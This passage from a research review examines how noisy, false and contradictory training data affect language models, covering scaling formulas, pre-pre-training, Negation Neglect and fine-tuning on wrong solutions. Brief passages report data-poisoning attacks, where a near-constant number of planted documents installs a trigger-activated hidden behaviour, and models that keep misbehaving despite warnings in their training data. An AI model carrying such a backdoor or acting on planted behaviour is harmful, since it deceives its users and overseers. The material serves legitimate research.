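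Peng and Jin attribute the result to averaging across examples. They took a GPT-2 model with random weights and measured each example's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights. They then compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs of clean examples averaged 0.52, while pairs with at least one corrupted example averaged about 0.001. The sum of similar gradients grows in proportion to their number, but the sum of unrelated gradients grows only with the square root of their number. With half of the data corrupted, going from four examples to eight multiplied the combined clean gradient by 1.9 and the combined noise by 1.45.

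This is why heavy noise required larger batches. At a 33% error rate, Peng and Jin doubled the batch size. At 50%, they used about 5.9 million tokens per weight update instead of 0.49 million, and made 100,000 updates instead of 600,000.

However, Peng and Jin measured the gradients before any training, when almost every clean example pushes the model to learn which tokens are common, so the gradients agree. Later in training, the model learns more varied things from different examples, so their gradients probably agree less. They also report that the loss varied less from batch to batch, by a factor of 3.9, when batches were 16 times larger. But the factor was the same for a model trained on clean data, and averaging 16 times as many independent examples should reduce the variation by a factor of 4 with or without noise.

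### How much information a wrong label destroys

Peng and Jin also calculate how much a noisy label still reveals about the true one. Suppose there are $n$ equally common labels, and a label is wrong with probability $e$, in which case it is a random pick from the other $n-1$. The share of information lost is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the noisy label, divided by the uncertainty before:

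$$\frac{-(1-e)\log_2(1-e) - e\log_2 e + e\log_2(n-1)}{\log_2 n}.$$

The first two terms on top are the bits needed to tell whether the label is wrong. The last term is the average number of bits needed to find the right label when the given one is wrong.

With two labels and an error rate of 50%, this is

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0}{1} = 1,$$

so all the information is lost. The observed label is no better than a coin toss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 15.6 and the share is

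$$\frac{1 + 0.5 \times 15.6}{15.6} \approx 0.56.$$

The observed token is right half the time, while each other token has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the right one. A 50% error rate therefore leaves 44% of the information in a token, although it makes yes/no labels worthless.

The formula helps to explain why random token noise does so little harm, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's performance will drop. At a 50% error rate, it gives an information loss of 78% for ten labels and 65% for a hundred, so the image classifiers should have lost less accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell by 17 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on CIFAR-10. Peng and Jin say that other factors, such as the amount of data, interfere with the effect of $n$. The two datasets are the same size, so CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class. The formula also ignores context. The GPT-2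 trained on clean data had a loss of 2.87 nats, or about 4.1 bits, per token, so the preceding text had already removed most of the 15.6 bits of uncertainty.

Peng and Jin argue that a rich context protects a model against corrupted training data because it leaves fewer plausible answers. To test this, they trained one transformer to translate English sentences into German and another to summarise news articles. Both had the same design and 287,113 training examples, but almost all the sentences had under 153 tokens, while some articles had over 2,000. When half of the target texts were flawed, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation, although the gap is smaller in nats.

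This is weak support, because the two tasks differ in much more than the length of the input, as Peng and Jin acknowledge. The flawed texts came from an early version of each model, trained for about 5,000 steps, so their errors weren't random and differed between the tasks. The translation errors may simply have been worse. A cleaner test would keep the task and the errors the same and shorten the input.

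### Whole sequences of gibberish

Noise raises the loss much less when it comes in separate sequences, as in the experiments by Ru and colleagues. They drew random tokens from a distribution that was uniform except for about 100 more frequent tokens, since some tokens are especially common in real gibberish. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. If the model had assigned a fifth of its probability to noise at every token, its loss would have risen by up to 0.22 nats, or about 8%.

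Ru and colleagues have a proof that helps explain this. They assume that no beginning of a gibberish sequence could also begin a clean one, so a sufficiently flexible model can learn separate predictions for the two. They show that if the share of noise is below a threshold, fitting the noise at the expense of clean text would raise the total training loss. The assumption fails for the first token or two of a sequence, and completely for Peng and Jin's noise, where the context is always clean. The proof also concerns the best possible model and doesn't show that training will find it.

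The theory did correctly predict that noise would be less harmful if the model could predict it better. Ru and colleagues tested this with noise from a narrow band of the vocabulary, on which the best possible loss is about 7.6 nats, compared with about 10.8 for uniform noise. As they expected, loss on clean text was lower than with uniform noise. They suggest that the same reasoning explains why one model can learn several languages. French doesn't help a model predict English, but a few words are enough to tell which language a text is in.

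The 1.5% drop in task accuracy that Ru and colleagues report comes from the narrow-band model with a linear classifier. Ordinary random noise had no visible effect on the average over the same four text classification tasks:

| Pre-training data | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1% random noise | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5% random noise | 71.1% | 70.9% |
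| 20% random noise | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5% narrow-band noise | 69.8% | 71.1% |

They also propose a remedy that trains the classifier to react less to small disturbances in the model's internal representations. It raised the clean model's average by about 0.7 points with either classifier, but raised the average of the model with 20% noise by only 0.2 points with one classifier and 0.5 with the other. It therefore seems to improve classifier training in general rather than repair damage from noise.

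### The mode switch

A model trained on both correct and faulty text can learn to produce either, depending on the prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 1*, trained transformers on strings from artificial grammars, some of which contained mistakes. A trained model completed a string correctly if the beginning it was given was correct, and kept making mistakes if the beginning contained them. Given no beginning, it produced faulty strings about as often as they had occurred in training. Allen-Zhu and Li call this behavior a mode switch.

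The switch explains how a model can fit noisy data closely without becoming worse on clean text. It works only if the model can tell which kind of text is coming, which is possible with Ru and colleagues' gibberish but not with Peng and Jin's scattered targets.

Models trained only on correct strings coped badly with faulty beginnings, whereas models that had also seen faulty strings in training could often recover from them. These models recovered only at a low temperature, where a model sticks to its most probable tokens. At the normal temperature, they reproduced the mixture of correct and faulty strings they had learned. Measured robustness therefore depended on the sampling temperature.

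### Making up for noise with more data

If noise mainly dilutes the clean text, more data should compensate for it. Subramanyam and colleagues based their formula for this on the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) had estimated from over 400 language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their full formula is

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta} Q^{\gamma}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}.$$

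As before, $D$ is the amount of training data and $Q$ is the share of clean samples. $N$ is the number of weights, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and a model of unlimited size. When $Q = 1$, the formula is the original Chinchilla law.

For language modelling, they trained a small Llama-style transformer on about 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens, with between 0% and 50% of the samples noisy. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 63 runs. They then fitted the formula's constants to the measured losses, using an error measure that gives less weight to outliers. Because all the models were the same size, the fit could not estimate the $N$ term separately, so the fitted $E$ includes its contribution.

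The results were $\beta \approx 0.396$ and $\gamma \approx 0.401$, which imply that a half-noisy corpus is about as useful as a clean corpus half its size. They also imply that the damage from noise shrinks about 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in data. The measured losses fit this prediction at smaller data sizes, but not at the largest.

| Training tokens | Loss, clean | Loss, half the samples noisy | Measured rise | Rise in the fitted formula |
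|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Judging by a curve through the three clean losses, the half-noisy corpora of 100 million and 1 billion tokens were each as useful as clean corpora about half their size, but the one with 10 billion tokens was only as useful as a clean corpus about a third its size. At that size, adding the noisy half was worse than training on the clean half alone. The small model may have run short of capacity, so that what it learned about the noise displaced something useful. The formula can't represent this, because it treats the effects of model size and data quality separately. Testing this explanation would require experiments with several model sizes. Until then, it would be risky to conclude from the formula that noise becomes harmless at trillions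 of tokens.

The exponents also depend on the kind of noise and the training settings. In Subramanyam and colleagues' translation experiments, where the noise blanked out half of the tokens in a sample instead of replacing them with false ones, $\gamma$ was only about 0.17. For language modelling, $\gamma$ stayed near 0.39 at ordinary learning rates (which set the size of each weight update) but fell to 0.18 when the rate was too high and to 0.04 when it was too low.

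### Junk data and memory for facts

Average loss can also hide damage to what a model remembers. Guo, Peng and colleagues write in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) that noise in web text can reduce a model's knowledge capacity by up to 20 times. The figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024).

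That paper measures how many bits of factual knowledge a model stores per weight, using invented biographies. In the experiment behind the figure, seven eighths of the training tokens were junk. After seeing each useful biography 100 times, the model stored about a twentieth as much as a model trained without junk for the same number of exposures. With 300 exposures it stored about a third as much as that junk-free model, and with 1,000 it came within a factor of 1.3.

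The junk, however, was made up of well-formed biographies rather than gibberish, and it covered so many other people that the model rarely saw the same biography twice. Each one contained facts that the model could in principle memorise, so they competed with the useful ones. Junk that repeated a small set of biographies did no such damage. The loss also shrank from twentyfold to about twofold when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a web address might mark a reliable source. As with the mode switch, the model did better once it could tell the two kinds of text apart.

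The twentyfold figure is therefore an extreme case and is weak evidence about the effects of random noise. But it shows that two corpora with the same share of bad text can have very different effects. The noise experiments could also have missed damage to a model's knowledge of rarely mentioned facts, because neither loss on web text nor accuracy on four classification tasks would necessarily detect it.

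### Preparing a model for noise

Guo and colleagues tried to make the model itself more tolerant of noise. Before ordinary pre-training, they briefly trained it on artificial sequences, a stage they call pre-pre-training. The sequences came from 1,000 small recurrent networks, which are simpler relatives of the LSTM. These networks had random weights and received no training. At each step, a network updated its memory $h_t$ and drew the next token $x_t$:

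$$h_t = A\,e_{x_{t-1}} + W h_{t-1}, \qquad x_t \sim \text{softmax}(C h_t).$$

Here $e_{x_{t-1}}$ marks the previous token, $A$, $W$ and $C$ are tables of random numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The memory held 64 numbers. The output is meaningless, but earlier tokens affect the memory, so the output has a structure that a model could learn.

The main experiments trained a transformer with 160 million weights for 500 steps on artificial sequences and then for 10,000 steps on web text, about 655 million tokens. Random tokens replaced up to half of the sequences in the web text. Guo and colleagues compared this with leaving out the first 500 steps and with using three other sources for them: independent random tokens, strings of correctly matched brackets of 64 kinds, and extra clean web text. The table shows the loss on clean text, averaged over three runs.

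| Preparation | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.627 | 3.659 | 3.719 | 3.818 |
| Random tokens | 3.621 | 3.654 | 3.710 | 3.792 |
| Brackets | 3.619 | 3.645 | 3.703 | 3.798 |
| Clean web text | 3.613 | 3.635 | 3.703 | 3.786 |
| Random networks | 3.603 | 3.628 | 3.681 | 3.761 |

The random networks gave the best result at every noise level, and their advantage over no preparation grew from 0.024 to 0.057 nats. They also beat extra clean text, so the benefit doesn't come from additional training alone. At 50% noise, though, random tokens gave nearly half that gain.

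The benefit was larger in a model with 1 billion weights. Preparing it with 1,000 steps on artificial sequences (65 million tokens) lowered its loss by 0.10 to 0.15 nats at noise levels from 0% to 15%. At 15% noise, the prepared model reached the unprepared model's final loss with 49% fewer tokens of web text, or about 45% fewer steps including the preparation. It also did better on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with a perplexity of 94 after training with 15% noise, compared with 160 for the unprepared model.

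Guo and colleagues then varied the artificial source:

- **Number of networks.** Sequences from one or ten networks helped little. The benefit appeared at around 100 and was greatest at about 1,000.
- **Size of the memory.** Networks with 16 to 64 numbers in memory worked best. With 512 or more, most of the gain disappeared, probably because the sequences became too hard for the model to learn.
- **Vocabulary.** Sequences that used only a small part of the vocabulary gave a smaller benefit.
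- **Length of preparation.** At 30% noise, 100 steps did slight harm, 200 made no difference and 500 were about the best.

Guo and colleagues also built imitations of the random networks' output that matched how often single tokens, pairs or triples occurred, but not the longer patterns. The imitations lowered the loss by at most 0.014 nats, while the original sequences lowered it by 0.026 to 0.052. The researchers conclude that the benefit depends on longer-range structure.

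The paper's description of the networks doesn't quite fit this conclusion. By a rough calculation, random weights of the stated sizes would give nearly every token a probability within a few percent of the average. The sequences would be almost indistinguishable from independent random tokens and have very little structure to learn. Since random tokens gave clearly worse results, the networks in the experiments probably differed from the description.

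### Attention between corrupted tokens

To find out what the preparation changes, Guo and colleagues looked at the models' attention. They took clean text, replaced some tokens at random and measured how much attention the corrupted positions paid to earlier corrupted positions:

$$r = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \; \sum_{j \in C_i} w_{ij},$$

where $C$ is the set of corrupted positions, $C_i$ contains the corrupted positions that position $i$ can attend to, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that $i$ gives to $j$. A value of 0.3 means that 30% of the attention goes to other noise. They interpret a high value as a sign that the model uses noise to predict noise.

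At the start of pre-training, the prepared models had a higher value than the unprepared models, so the artificial sequences had not taught them to ignore noise. Within the first 2,000 steps on noisy text, the prepared models' value fell below the unprepared models' rising value, and it stayed lower. The difference was mostly in the later layers, 8 to 11. Guo and colleagues conclude that the preparation changes the course of later training.

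The measure was taken on text that mixed clean and corrupted tokens, which the models in the main experiments had not met in training. Their training noise filled whole sequences, where all attention necessarily goes to noise. Attention to earlier noise also isn't necessarily harmful. A model with a mode switch has to attend to earlier tokens to recognise that a sequence is gibberish, and doing so protects its predictions for clean text. To show that this attention causes the damage, researchers would have to suppress it during training and see whether the loss on clean text falls.

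### Does a stronger starting bias protect?

Pre-pre-training changes a model's inductive bias before it sees any text. Most of the benefit was already present on clean data, so that part doesn't show that a stronger bias protects against noise. In the smaller model, 50% noise raised the loss by 0.191 nats without pre-pre-training and by 0.158 nats with it, a reduction of about a sixth.

Longer training makes this clearer. After 20,000 steps, 50% noise raised the unprepared model's loss by 0.150 nats and the prepared model's by 0.140. A model trained for 20,000 steps with half of its sequences noisy has seen as much clean text as one trained for 10,000 steps without noise. Without preparation, the losses of these two models were 3.656 and 3.627, a difference of 0.03 nats. Most of the damage in the shorter runs therefore came from having less clean text. Preparation lowered the loss by 0.031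 nats in the noisy case and 0.024 in the clean one, so it seems mainly to help the model learn from a limited amount of text. A helpful soft bias should have this effect, and McCoy and Griffiths found a similar pattern when they gave a network a Bayesian learner's bias.

The experiments with different sources also count against a simple link between robustness and the strength of a bias. A model trained on the output of one network should acquire a more specific bias than a model trained on the output of a thousand, yet it gained almost nothing. Guo and colleagues looked for a source with little bias of its own. A broad bias towards treating earlier tokens as relevant to later ones did help, and it suits real text but not random tokens. This fits the view that robustness depends on how well a bias suits the target. Nobody measured the strength of the bias, for example by counting how many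 contradictory examples would overturn it.

All of these models are small by current standards and were trained briefly. Guo and colleagues trained their largest model on about 1.6 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight, while developers train current models on trillions. The benefit of preparation shrank when the smaller model trained for twice as long, so the benefit may be much smaller at full scale.

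Uniformly random tokens are also an easy kind of noise, because a model can learn nothing from them except how often each token occurs. Guo and colleagues tested two other artificial kinds, shuffled tokens and short random spans, and the preparation helped with both. For more realistic noise, they used another language model to score documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and trained on the third that were hardest to predict. The preparation helped more there than on the easiest third. However, a document can be hard to predict because it is unusual and valuable, and the hardest third included directory entries for bank branches, event-venue listings and advertising phrases. Much of that text follows templates that a model can learn, so its faults don't cancel out as random tokens do.

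## Contradictory and false statements in training text

False statements on the web are usually grammatical, and many recur across documents. When two encyclopaedias disagree about a composer's birth year, neither date looks like noise. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses the term intra-memory conflict for cases where contradictory training data make a model uncertain about a fact and its answers unstable. To find out which of two answers a model favours, researchers need to control how often each appears in the training data.

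### Problems solved rightly and wrongly

Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one wrong solution. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another all the errors for each type of problem came from a single false rule.

A model that only copied these frequencies would have an aggregate share (the correct answer's probability measured against all possible errors) of 50%, so a higher share is evidence of a bias toward correct answers. The values in the table are averages over four training runs.

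| Weights | Random errors | False rule | False rule, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

On the first corpus, only the largest model preferred correct answers to random errors. The smaller models may have scored low simply because they were weak at arithmetic. On a second corpus, which did not pair a right and a wrong solution to each problem, the preference already appeared at 12 million weights (57.6%) and reached 59.4% in the largest model, at 86 million.

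No model preferred correct answers to those of the false rule. The models chose the rule's answers slightly more often (third column), but those answers were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, and most of the gap disappeared when the answers were of equal length. The result was similar in ordinary prose. When Krestnikov swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, the models preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

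When some training solutions follow a correct rule and others follow a single false rule, models prefer the more frequent rule. The smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Random errors have less effect when they are the majority. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, the largest model still assigned 36% of the probability to the correct answer, compared with the 20% it would have assigned by matching the proportions in the training text.

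The two kinds of error affected the models' written answers very differently. When the largest model always chose the most probable token, it solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors but only 35.5% after training on the false rule. This gap doesn't require a preference for the truth, because random errors split their probability among many wrong answers, while the false rule puts it all on one.

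Models can also learn a consistent pattern that is extremely rare in their training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of planted documents needed to install a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew. The clean text didn't train the behaviour away, probably because the behaviour depended on a trigger phrase that clean text rarely or never contained.

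### Why compression doesn't explain the preference

In the first version of his single-author preprint, Krestnikov's main argument was that models prefer correct answers because correct answers are easier to compress. He withdrew this argument in the latest revision. A learner that prefers short descriptions should favour the truth over random errors but not over a coherent false rule, and the results roughly matched this prediction.

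If compression were the cause, however, the preference should grow as the false answers become harder to describe. In one of Krestnikov's two tests of this, the corpus used up to ten false rules and picked one at random for each problem, so a learner would also need to record which rule applied. Pair accuracy jumped from one rule to two, which was the central evidence in the first version of the preprint, but the bias in the pairwise test accounts for that jump. The aggregate share didn't rise, and with ten rules it had fallen from 48% to 39%.

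The other experiment used a single false rule of adjustable length. Instead of $a \times b$, the false solution gave

$$a \times b + T[\,|a| \bmod L\,],$$

where $T$ is a fixed table of $L$ numbers. A longer table takes more bits to store. As $L$ rose from 1 to 64, the largest model's share for the correct answer rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but only when Krestnikov compared it with the one false answer in the corpus. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over all the entries, which leaves less for that particular answer. Compared with every answer the table could produce, the correct answer's share was 55.6% with one entry and 51.3% with 64. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for his experiments and not as a mechanism he has measured.

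The one-entry table is also an exception to the main result. Although it is a single coherent rule, the correct answer had a share above 50% at every model size. Unlike Krestnikov's other false rules, this one corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the remaining steps correct, but he has no tested explanation for the different result.

### Errors that a model can predict

A later experiment varied how easily a model could predict the error. Krestnikov used a table of ten numbers and changed only the rule for choosing an entry. The easiest version used the last digit of one number in the problem, and harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. He trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights and tested them on new problems, scoring the correct answer against the same set of about 17 possible errors each time.

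| How the corpus chose its errors | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54–57% |
| By a formula that no model learned | 53–56% |
| By the sum of two or three digits | 48–49% |
| By one digit | 43–45% |

The share fell as the errors became easier to predict, and the formula that no model learned had the same effect as chance.

The model with 474 million weights gave about 43% of the probability to the correct answer, about 24% to the false answer chosen by the digit, and about a third to other errors. Although the correct answer's share was below half, it was still much more likely than the false one. A model that had fully learned both the arithmetic and the false rule, and copied their frequencies, would have given each answer 50% and the other errors nothing. Part of the shortfall from 50% may therefore be uncertainty about the arithmetic. Krestnikov says his saved results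 can't separate this from a shift towards the false rule. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic to begin with.

### Documents that deny their own claims

Krestnikov's models could distinguish reliable solutions from unreliable ones only by their content. Real documents often contain explicit signals of reliability, such as a fact-checker's verdict or a scientific paper's retraction notice. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model takes account of such signals during fine-tuning.

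Researchers made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python. For each claim, they generated thousands of varied documents that treated it as true, and added several sentences before and after each document to warn that the story was false. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion weights, on the documents for one claim at a time. They then asked the model 50 questions about the claim and measured its "belief rate", the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

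| Condition | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.5% |
| After fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| After fine-tuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings placed in the prompt | 15.3% |

The last row shows that the model could usually interpret the warnings when they were in its context. In fine-tuning, the warnings made almost no difference, even when Mayne and colleagues repeated them before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. The same thing happened with Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model's belief rate still rose from 12% to over 97% when the documents instead described their claims as fictional, or as having a 3% chance of being true.

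Two changes to the documents lowered the belief rate. It fell to 39.9% when the warnings also gave the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner. When the denial was part of the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", it fell to 0% for one of two claims and 7% for the other. The second claim was about an invented man who, according to the documents, was not a dentist. The model denied that he was one in open-ended answers but still filled in blanks with "dentist", so it had apparently learned to associate his name with the word.

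Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, repeated the basic experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, using some of the same documents and some new ones. After fine-tuning on documents with warnings, the model identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. This test is stricter than the one Mayne and colleagues used, because an answer that avoids the claim doesn't count as a success. Still, models that had never seen the warnings scored about the same.

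### Why the warnings have so little effect

Mayne and colleagues propose that models have an inductive bias towards representing the claims as true. To test this, they fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on documents about an invented 2015 eruption of Mount Vesuvius, with repeated warnings that the claim was false, while also training it to answer 150 questions without accepting the claim. The model learned to do both, and its loss on new documents of this kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, exactly as it did without the questions. When they continued training on the documents alone, the belief rate quickly rose.

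The model could therefore fit the documents equally well whether or not it treated the eruption as real, and ordinary training moved it towards treating it as real. This preference is an inductive bias in the strict sense, although the experiment doesn't show where it comes from.

The training data may allow the model to learn that Sheeran won a medal despite the warnings. Every document about his medal has a warning, so the model never has to predict what a document about him would look like without one. It can therefore learn either that Sheeran won or that he won in stories with this kind of warning, with the same loss. A denial inside the sentence changes the words that the model has to predict, so a model that expects "won" is penalized each time the text says "did not win". Another possible factor, suggested by Penman, is that the warning contributes far fewer tokens to the loss than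 the rest of the document.

Warnings against misbehaviour can fail in the same way. Mayne and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on conversations in which an assistant misbehaved, each with a warning not to respond that way. The model then misbehaved about as often as one trained on the same conversations without warnings. This did not happen with every model they tried.

In training data, an explicit instruction to state a falsehood may do more harm than a document that presents it as fact. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares the two kinds of data for twelve false facts and reports that the documents caused less misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour in general, for eleven of them. With both kinds of data, misalignment was greater when the model still believed the true fact after training.

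Penman's remedy changes the training instead of the text. He trained small networks, which he calls Goggles, to alter the weight updates that each document produces. The target was the answers that the original model gives when its prompt says the document is fictional. He then froze the networks and used them while fine-tuning on new documents that had no warnings. The resulting models identified the content as fictional about 91% of the time and did no worse than the original model on two general benchmarks. A simpler method, which trains the model directly on the target answers, worked at least as well on the two claims he tried it on, but it needs new questions and answers for every topic. The Goggles show that a model can learn a story and also learn that it is fictional, but they don't explain why ordinary fine-tuning fails to teach the model that it is fictional.

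### Learning which sources to trust

Models can learn to weigh the reliability of a source if the training data reward it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, with a random alias in place of each person's name. Separate definitions linked the aliases to names, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random tags, one used for definitions that always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data and the other for definitions that never did.

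In a second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, with no questions that could reveal which definitions were right. It later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights, and it grew with model size and with the consistency of the tags in the first stage.

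The learning was incomplete, however. In the first stage, the model partly absorbed even the false definitions, which slightly reduced its accuracy. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly who a new alias stood for, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag.

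The tags were more useful for prediction than the warnings. A tag indicated whether a definition would help answer questions in other documents, so the model could lower its loss by using the tag. The warnings in *Negation Neglect* came with every document about a claim, and nothing else in the fine-tuning data depended on whether the claim was true. This difference probably explains much of the gap in results, but no experiment has varied it alone.

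Models may learn to track truth from ordinary text for a similar reason. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) studied data in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so knowing whether earlier statements are true helps predict later ones. A one-layer transformer first memorised individual facts and only much later developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones. This resembles the mode switch in transformers trained on partly faulty strings.

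Developers could also label sources directly. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tests this by putting each document's web address before its text. Adding the addresses improved models with 600 million to 8 billion weights. Training ended with a period without addresses, during which the models learned to work without them. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores of a standard model trained on 100 billion.

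These gains are only weak evidence that the models learned which sites to trust. Scrambled addresses also worked in *Metadata Conditioning*, so the main benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source rather than from the information in a site's name. Quality scores have had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found no noticeable benefit from them, while *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that sufficiently fine-grained scores helped about as much as addresses. Training speed and benchmark scores don't show whether a model rejects a false claim from a poor source. Even a model that prefers credible sources might accept such a claim, since *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating a claim in the prompt can override that preference.

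### Contradicting facts learned earlier

Krestnikov's corpora presented right and wrong answers together, but facts also change, and a developer may want to update a model that has already learned the old version. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues tested how this affects the model's other knowledge (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025). They trained GPT-2 on 2,000 simple facts, then on 1,000 new ones that didn't conflict with them, and finally on 1,000 statements that contradicted the second set. The contradictions had nothing to do with the original 2,000 facts, so any loss of accuracy on those facts was a side effect.

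Adding new facts did little harm. The smallest GPT-2 still answered about 93% of the original questions correctly, and over 98% when the researchers updated only the parts of the network that earlier training had used least. Contradictory facts did severe damage, and restricting the updates to little-used parts did not prevent it. Clemente and colleagues report that accuracy on the unrelated facts fell below 60% after only 10 to 100 contradictions. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and the largest GPT-2 showed the same pattern.

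The damage may result from the extra training that contradictions need. With full fine-tuning, the models took twice as many passes to learn contradictory facts as to learn new ones, which gave their weights more opportunity to change. This can't be the whole explanation, because the damage also occurred when the models were trained on both kinds of fact with the same settings under LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights.

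Their conclusion that neural networks have a fundamental problem with contradictions is stronger than the evidence supports. The models were small and old, and the facts were single sentences in a few fixed forms. The final stage of training also contained only contradictions, so nothing in the data reinforced the older facts. Penman's experiments are weak evidence that the damage can be avoided. He fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on false documents, in some cases mixed with ordinary web text. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, went from 43% to 49%, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, went from 70% to 67%. But these benchmarks measure general knowledge and reasoning, and might not detect the loss of a few thousand recently learned facts.

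Clemente and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to detect whether a statement was new to the model, familiar or contradictory. It was right about 95% of the time for a pre-trained model. A developer could use the classifier to set contradictions aside before training on them, though it can't identify which side of a contradiction is true.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

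Krestnikov could calculate what pure copying would score because he had written all of his models' training data. This is usually impossible with a pre-trained model. Mayne and colleagues could check that their models rejected the claim about Sheeran beforehand, but not how many documents about him or Olympic sprinting were in the pre-training data, or how reliable those documents were. Krestnikov's models, however, were trained only on a narrow kind of mathematics, so they could not have interpreted a warning. Only a model with broad pre-training can show the gap between interpreting a warning in a prompt and learning from one in training.

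Fine-tuning also presents false claims in an unusually concentrated form. A model may see thousands of documents about one invented event within a short period of training, whereas a rumour in pre-training data is scattered through trillions of tokens. Models generally treat Harry Potter as fictional, although their training text contains his story many times. This could mean that they learn from context during pre-training, or only that many other documents describe him as a character in a book.

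To tell these explanations apart, researchers could pre-train models on false claims with explicit warnings and vary whether other documents independently deny the claims. If warnings start to work once a model has trained on many warned claims paired with independent denials, the failure in fine-tuning would reflect a lack of relevant training data rather than a fixed bias. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this idea, with mixed to negative results.

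## Wrong answers in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pre-trained models usually withstand wrong labels better than models trained from scratch. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) found that image classifiers trained on corrupted labels made fewer errors if they were first pre-trained on a large, separate image dataset. A pre-trained network already represents many features that distinguish classes, so it mostly has to learn which features go with which label, and a modest number of correct examples can be enough for that.

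Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022) reported a similar result for language models in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. Fine-tuned models came close to their best results even when the labels were extremely noisy. However, they learned mainly from frequent patterns and largely failed on tasks with few examples, such as recognising rare names. This reliance on frequent patterns could explain both results, since a correct label that occurs only once or twice looks much like an error.

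Each item in these classification tasks has one label, but developers now often fine-tune larger models on complete worked solutions, in which one step can be wrong while the others are right. According to *Shape of Thought*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) found that language models tolerated many isolated miscalculations but very few errors that spread to later steps.

### Solutions that end in a wrong answer

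*Shape of Thought* fine-tuned models on human-written solutions, on model-written solutions that reached the correct answer, and on model-written solutions that reached a wrong one. It sampled 64 solutions to each problem from Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model than any it fine-tuned, and picked one correct and one wrong solution where possible. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP) and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the highest test accuracy each model reached during training.

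| Task | Model | Human-written | Model-written, correct answer | Model-written, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma 2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Gemma 9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MBPP | Gemma 2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
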